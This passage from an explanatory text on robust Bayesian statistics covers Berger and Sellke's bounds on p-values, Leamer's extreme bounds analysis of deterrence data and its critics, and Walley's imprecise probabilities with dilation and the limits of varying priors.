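| Symmetric, with one peak at zero | 29.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Normal, centred on zero | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.4% |

To bring the posterior probability of the null down to 5% with a symmetric prior, an analyst would have to give the null a prior probability of 15% and then choose the symmetric spread that most favours the alternative. Berger and Sellke doubt that anyone would tolerate such a biased Bayesian analysis, yet experimenters routinely reject hypotheses at p = 0.05.

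Much of the gap arises because the p-value for a result of 1.96 standard errors is calculated as if we knew only that the result was 1.96 or more. If that were all we knew, the probability of the null could be as low as 4.8%. But a result that barely reaches 1.96 is much weaker evidence than a typical result beyond it. Berger and Sellke imagine an astronomer who looks back over many tests in which half the null hypotheses turned out to be true. Among the tests with results between 1.96 and 2 standard errors, at least 22% of the nulls will have been true.

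If the lowest possible probability of the null is 29%, nobody using those priors should confidently reject it. But a minimum of 2% doesn't justify rejection, because the actual probability might still be much higher if the prior on the effect is wide, which favours the null. A low upper bound would justify it, but Berger and Sellke say that finding an upper bound requires subjective information about the effect. They suggest showing the Bayes factor over a wide range of priors, so that readers can find the value for their own prior.

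Every prior in the table also puts probability one half on an effect of exactly zero. In the same issue of the journal, Casella and Roger Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, argue that this isn't impartial. They say most experimenters want to know whether a new treatment is better, not whether it differs at all. They take the null to be "zero or worse" and spread its half of the prior over the negative effects. For normal data, the lowest posterior probability of the null over all symmetric priors with one peak is then exactly the one-sided p-value.

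Suppose the estimate is 1.645 standard errors above zero, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.05. If half the prior sits on exactly zero and negative effects are impossible, the probability of the null is at least 21%. If that half is instead spread below zero so that it mirrors the half above, the minimum is 5%. If the two halves can take any shape, the minimum is zero, because a prior can put the null's half on negative effects so large that the data rule them out. Casella and Berger call this last set of priors too broad to be of practical interest.

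Which bound to use depends on the question. An effect of exactly zero is a serious possibility for extrasensory perception, and Berger and Sellke argue that assuming one is often a good approximation when a tiny effect would make no practical difference. The assumption is harder to defend when an experimenter is comparing two active drugs that nobody expects to be equal.

### Extreme bounds in economics

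Economists encountered the same idea in a less mathematical setting. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that researchers fitted perhaps thousands of regressions and published the ones they liked. He used the slogan "The mapping is the message" to argue that they should report how their conclusions depended on their assumptions.

In his method, extreme bounds analysis, the analyst first sorts the predictors in a regression into those that certainly belong and those that are doubtful. The analyst then finds the smallest and largest estimates of the effect of interest over every way of dropping or combining the doubtful predictors. In Bayesian terms, the prior is centred on zero for the doubtful coefficients and flat for the others, and the bounds cover every possible width and correlation of the prior on the doubtful coefficients. The finding is fragile if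 the range between the bounds includes zero.

As an example, Leamer used data from 44 American states in 1950 to examine whether executions deter murder. An ordinary regression gave an estimate of 13 murders prevented per execution, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five readers with different views about which predictors belonged in the regression.

| Imagined reader | Predictors treated as certain to belong | Change in murders per execution |
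|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.6 to −0.9 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.9 to −10.2 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chances of conviction and execution | −28.7 to +1.9 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.6 to +12.4 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.3 to about +4 |

Only the first two readers would find deterrence however they treated their doubtful predictors. For the other three, the data can't determine whether there is a deterrent effect.

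Critics soon complained that hardly anything could pass the method's test. When Ross Levine and David Renelt applied a version of it to studies of economic growth in 1992, almost every published finding turned out to be fragile. Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected in 1997 that a single regression with the wrong sign fails a finding, so a researcher who runs enough regressions is bound to reject it. Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker had already argued, in *What will take the con out of econometrics?* (1985), that the bounds come from highly arbitrary restrictions on the model. Isaac Ehrlich, who had his own 1975 finding of a deterrent effect to defend, co-wrote *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, which exposed real flaws in the method by applying it to well-known models of demand and production.

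Ericsson shows one of them with a small example in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*. Suppose an outcome equals the first predictor minus three times the second, plus random noise, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.5. With 100 observations, a regression on both predictors estimates the first coefficient at about 1, its true value, with a standard error of 0.12. If the analyst drops the second predictor, the first coefficient picks up part of the second predictor's effect and its estimate falls to 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5. The extreme bounds therefore run from −0.5 to 1, and the finding counts as fragile, even though the full model is correct and its estimate is more than eight standard errors from zero.

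This mistake could have been avoided by checking the data, because the model without the second predictor fits far worse. Leamer and his colleague Herman Leonard proposed limiting the bounds to estimates that are plausible given the data, such as those inside a 95% region around the best fit. That rule would exclude zero here. It also brings the method closer to ordinary Bayesian analysis, which takes the fit to the data into account.

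A wide range can mean that the data are weak or that the set of priors is too broad, and the range alone doesn't show which. In Ericsson's example, nobody who had seen both fits would still want to drop the second predictor. In Leamer's, people disagreed about whether economic conditions or punishment belonged in the model, so the wide ranges reflected a real dispute.

### Keeping the set as the belief

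In most robust Bayesian analysis, the set of priors stands in for a single prior that the expert could in principle state. The statistician Peter Walley took a more radical view in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In his view, if the doctor's knowledge doesn't determine a single distribution, the set itself is the most accurate statement of what the doctor believes, and no single prior in it is the doctor's true one. This approach is called imprecise probability.

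The betting argument for priors required the doctor to buy or sell a ticket at a single price. Walley instead allows two prices, the most the doctor would pay for the ticket and the least the doctor would accept for it. The doctor declines to trade at any price in between. A bookmaker can't exploit someone for refusing a bet, so a person can avoid a Dutch book without having a precise probability for everything.

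Walley also proposed a model for someone who begins with almost no information about a response rate. The set contains every prior of the form

Beta(st, s(1−t)), with t anywhere between 0 and 1

where t is the prior mean and s is the number of imagined patients, which stays fixed. Before any data, the probability that the next patient responds can be anything from 0 to 1. After y of n patients respond, it lies between

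y/(n+s) and (y+s)/(n+s)

With s = 2, 12 responses out of 20 give a range from 12/22 to 14/22, or 0.545 to 0.636. The doctor would pay up to about 54p for a ticket worth £1 if the next patient responds, and would sell one for 64p or more. After 120 out of 200, the range is 0.594 to 0.604. A flat prior gives 0.591 and 0.599, and these single figures don't show that the second is based on ten times as much evidence.

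The range describes only how much the answer depends on the prior. With twenty patients, the credible interval for the response rate is much wider than this range under every prior in the set.

Critics object that a person who starts from complete ignorance can never learn. If the set has no limit on s, it includes priors worth a million imagined patients who all failed to respond, and others worth a million who all did. After the trial, the probability that the next patient responds still ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A larger trial doesn't help, because the set always includes priors with enough imagined patients to outweigh the real data. This is the conflict between robustness and learning that Owhadi and Scovel found in their brittleness results.

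Walley avoids the problem by fixing s, so the width of the range is s/(n+s) and shrinks as patients enrol. But with s fixed, his model no longer represents complete ignorance. Choosing s = 2 is a judgement about how fast to learn, and its main attraction is that the range then always contains the answers from both the flat prior and Jeffreys' prior. The model also leaves out anything the doctor knew, and the doctor's own answer for the next patient, 45%, is well below the range.

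A doctor who does know something can use a narrower set of priors. Suppose the doctor will commit only to a prior mean between 25% and 35% and a weight between 10 and 30 imagined patients. If 6 of 20 patients respond, as expected, the range for the next patient's chance of responding narrows from 25–35% to 27–33%. If 12 respond, the range becomes 39–52%, which is wider than before the trial.

This illustrates another objection, that new evidence can make a person's beliefs less precise. Here the loss of precision is reasonable, and even an advantage. Because the result conflicts with the doctor's expectations, the conclusion depends heavily on how much those expectations should count, and a single posterior doesn't show this dependence.

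Other cases are harder to defend. Suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin, and the doctor's probability that a drug works ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone who knows both facts then tells the doctor only whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the drug works, or that it landed tails and the drug doesn't. If they match, heads is exactly as probable as the drug working, so the doctor's probability of heads goes from 50% to a range of 10% to 80%. If they don't match, it goes to a range of 20% to 90%. The doctor knows in advance that either answer will replace a precise probability with a vague one. Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation.

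The usual reply is that the report ties the coin to something the doctor knows little about. Someone with a precise 80% probability that the drug works would move the probability of heads to 80% after hearing "match", and someone at 10% would move it to 10%. The doctor's set contains both priors, so the range for heads widens. This widening can still lead to odd behaviour. Suppose the doctor judges each bet by its worst case and can buy a £1 ticket on heads for 45p. The ticket is a good buy before the report and a bad one after it, so the doctor would pay to avoid hearing the report, even though it is free.

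Imprecise probabilities can also leave a choice undetermined. After 12 of 20 patients respond to the hospital's new drug, it is better under every prior in Walley's set than an existing drug known to help exactly half of patients. If the existing drug helps 60%, the new one is better under some of the priors and worse under others. Defenders reply that this describes the evidence honestly, and that an arbitrary prior would only hide how arbitrary the choice of drug is. The hospital still has to treat the next patient, so it needs a further rule. It could sensibly stay with the familiar drug or pick the option with the best worst case, but the probabilities don't supply either rule.

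### What changing the prior cannot do

Replacing one prior with a set still requires judgement. Somebody chose the 20% contamination, Leamer's list of doubtful predictors and Walley's s = 2. Rovetta (2026) says in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* that whether any statistical model is reasonable is a human conclusion, shaped by competence, creativity and moral values, and not a property of the model.

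The judgement is easier, however. The doctor can't say whether Beta(6,14) or the slightly narrower Beta(6.7,15.8) is more accurate, but can easily reject a prior that gives a 20% chance to the rate being exactly 60%. Leamer similarly says that choosing one particular prior is always "whimsical", but that saying only that the prior is centred on zero need not be. An analyst can still pick a set so narrow that the favoured conclusion is bound to survive. The analyst should therefore fix the set before the data come in, as with a list of alternative priors, and include priors that likely opponents would hold. Leamer thought researchers' focus on convincing themselves was a serious defect of work in his field.

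Agreement across the set also doesn't show that the answer is right. In another of Ericsson's examples, the outcome depends on the first predictor and on a third that the analyst never considers, each with a coefficient of 1. If those two have a correlation of 0.5 and the second predictor is irrelevant, the estimate for the first is about 1.5 whether or not the analyst includes the second, so the bounds are extremely narrow and exclude the true value of 1. Priors can share errors in the same way, as they did when language models from different companies gave nearly the same wrong coefficients.

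A stable answer removes one reason for doubt, because it shows that the conclusion didn't depend on which prior in the set was used. Removing the other reasons takes evidence whose errors are likely to differ. Leamer gives the arithmetic for two studies that may each be biased by an unknown amount. Averaging them halves the variance due to bias if the two biases are independent and equally uncertain, but doesn't reduce it if the studies share the same bias. A prior from animal experiments and one from earlier patients therefore provide a better test than two from doctors who trained together.

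Analysts usually change one prior at a time, which can miss the combined effect of several wrong priors. In the earlier blood pressure trial with a possible bias, prior means of 5 mmHg for the drug's effect and 0 for the bias led to an estimated effect of 7. Suppose a regulator requires at least 6. Lowering the prior mean for the effect to 3.5 gives an estimate of 6.25, and so does raising the prior mean for the bias to 1.5. The drug still meets the requirement after either change alone, but making both lowers the estimate to 5.5.

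The remedy is to vary the priors jointly, at least for the few parameters that affect the decision. The shortcut for Bayes factors from Bartoš and colleagues can vary two prior settings at once. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since three candidate priors for each of ten parameters make 59,049 combinations. Computing bounds over a set of priors is better in principle because it involves searching for the worst combination, but the search gets harder with each parameter, and the worst combination may be one that nobody would defend.

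Varying the prior does not test the likelihood. The analysis of the twenty patients assumes that they respond independently. If patients at the same clinic tend to respond alike, the trial might provide only as much information as 6 responses among 10 independent patients. Under a flat prior, the probability that the response rate exceeds 40% then falls from 96.5% to 90.1%, barely enough for the company to go ahead. Leamer suspected that researchers worry less about the likelihood than about the prior mainly because they are used to it. He admitted that he felt comfortable assuming normally distributed errors because most of his colleagues did, although he knew they did so only for convenience.

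Analysts can also vary the likelihood, and Berger's overview covers sets of likelihoods as well as sets of priors. But the list of possible models has no natural limit. Someone who adds rainfall to a model of crop yields might also add temperature, then soil depth, then soil grade. Leamer called this the horizon problem and saw no formal way to find out what the models under consideration leave out. He recommended starting with a wide range of models and then studying oddities in the data, because they may point to something that none of the models includes.

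Finally, an analyst may learn that the conclusion is sensitive to the prior without knowing what to do about it. The company's report showed that the decision depended on how many new patients the 72 earlier ones were worth, but not whether to run the larger trial. In such cases, Leamer advises either suspending judgement or working harder to narrow the set of priors. Berger's overview includes interactive elicitation, in which the analyst goes back to the expert with further questions. For the company, the most useful questions would be about how the earlier patients differed from the new ones.

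Where the analyses disagree also shows which data to collect. The doctor and the colleague disagree because twenty patients are too few, so the company could enrol more. If 12 of another twenty responded, the doctor's probability of a rate above 40% would rise to about 94%, and both analyses would support the larger trial.

More patients wouldn't help if the disagreement were about bias. Leamer compares this to measuring the width of a coin by giving rulers to a room full of volunteers and averaging their answers. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but by then the rulers are the main source of error and a micrometer is needed. Many economists eventually drew a similar conclusion. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke agreed with Leamer's diagnosis of their field but not necessarily with his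 cure. They trusted better research designs, such as randomised experiments, more than tests of how much a weak design's results change with its assumptions.
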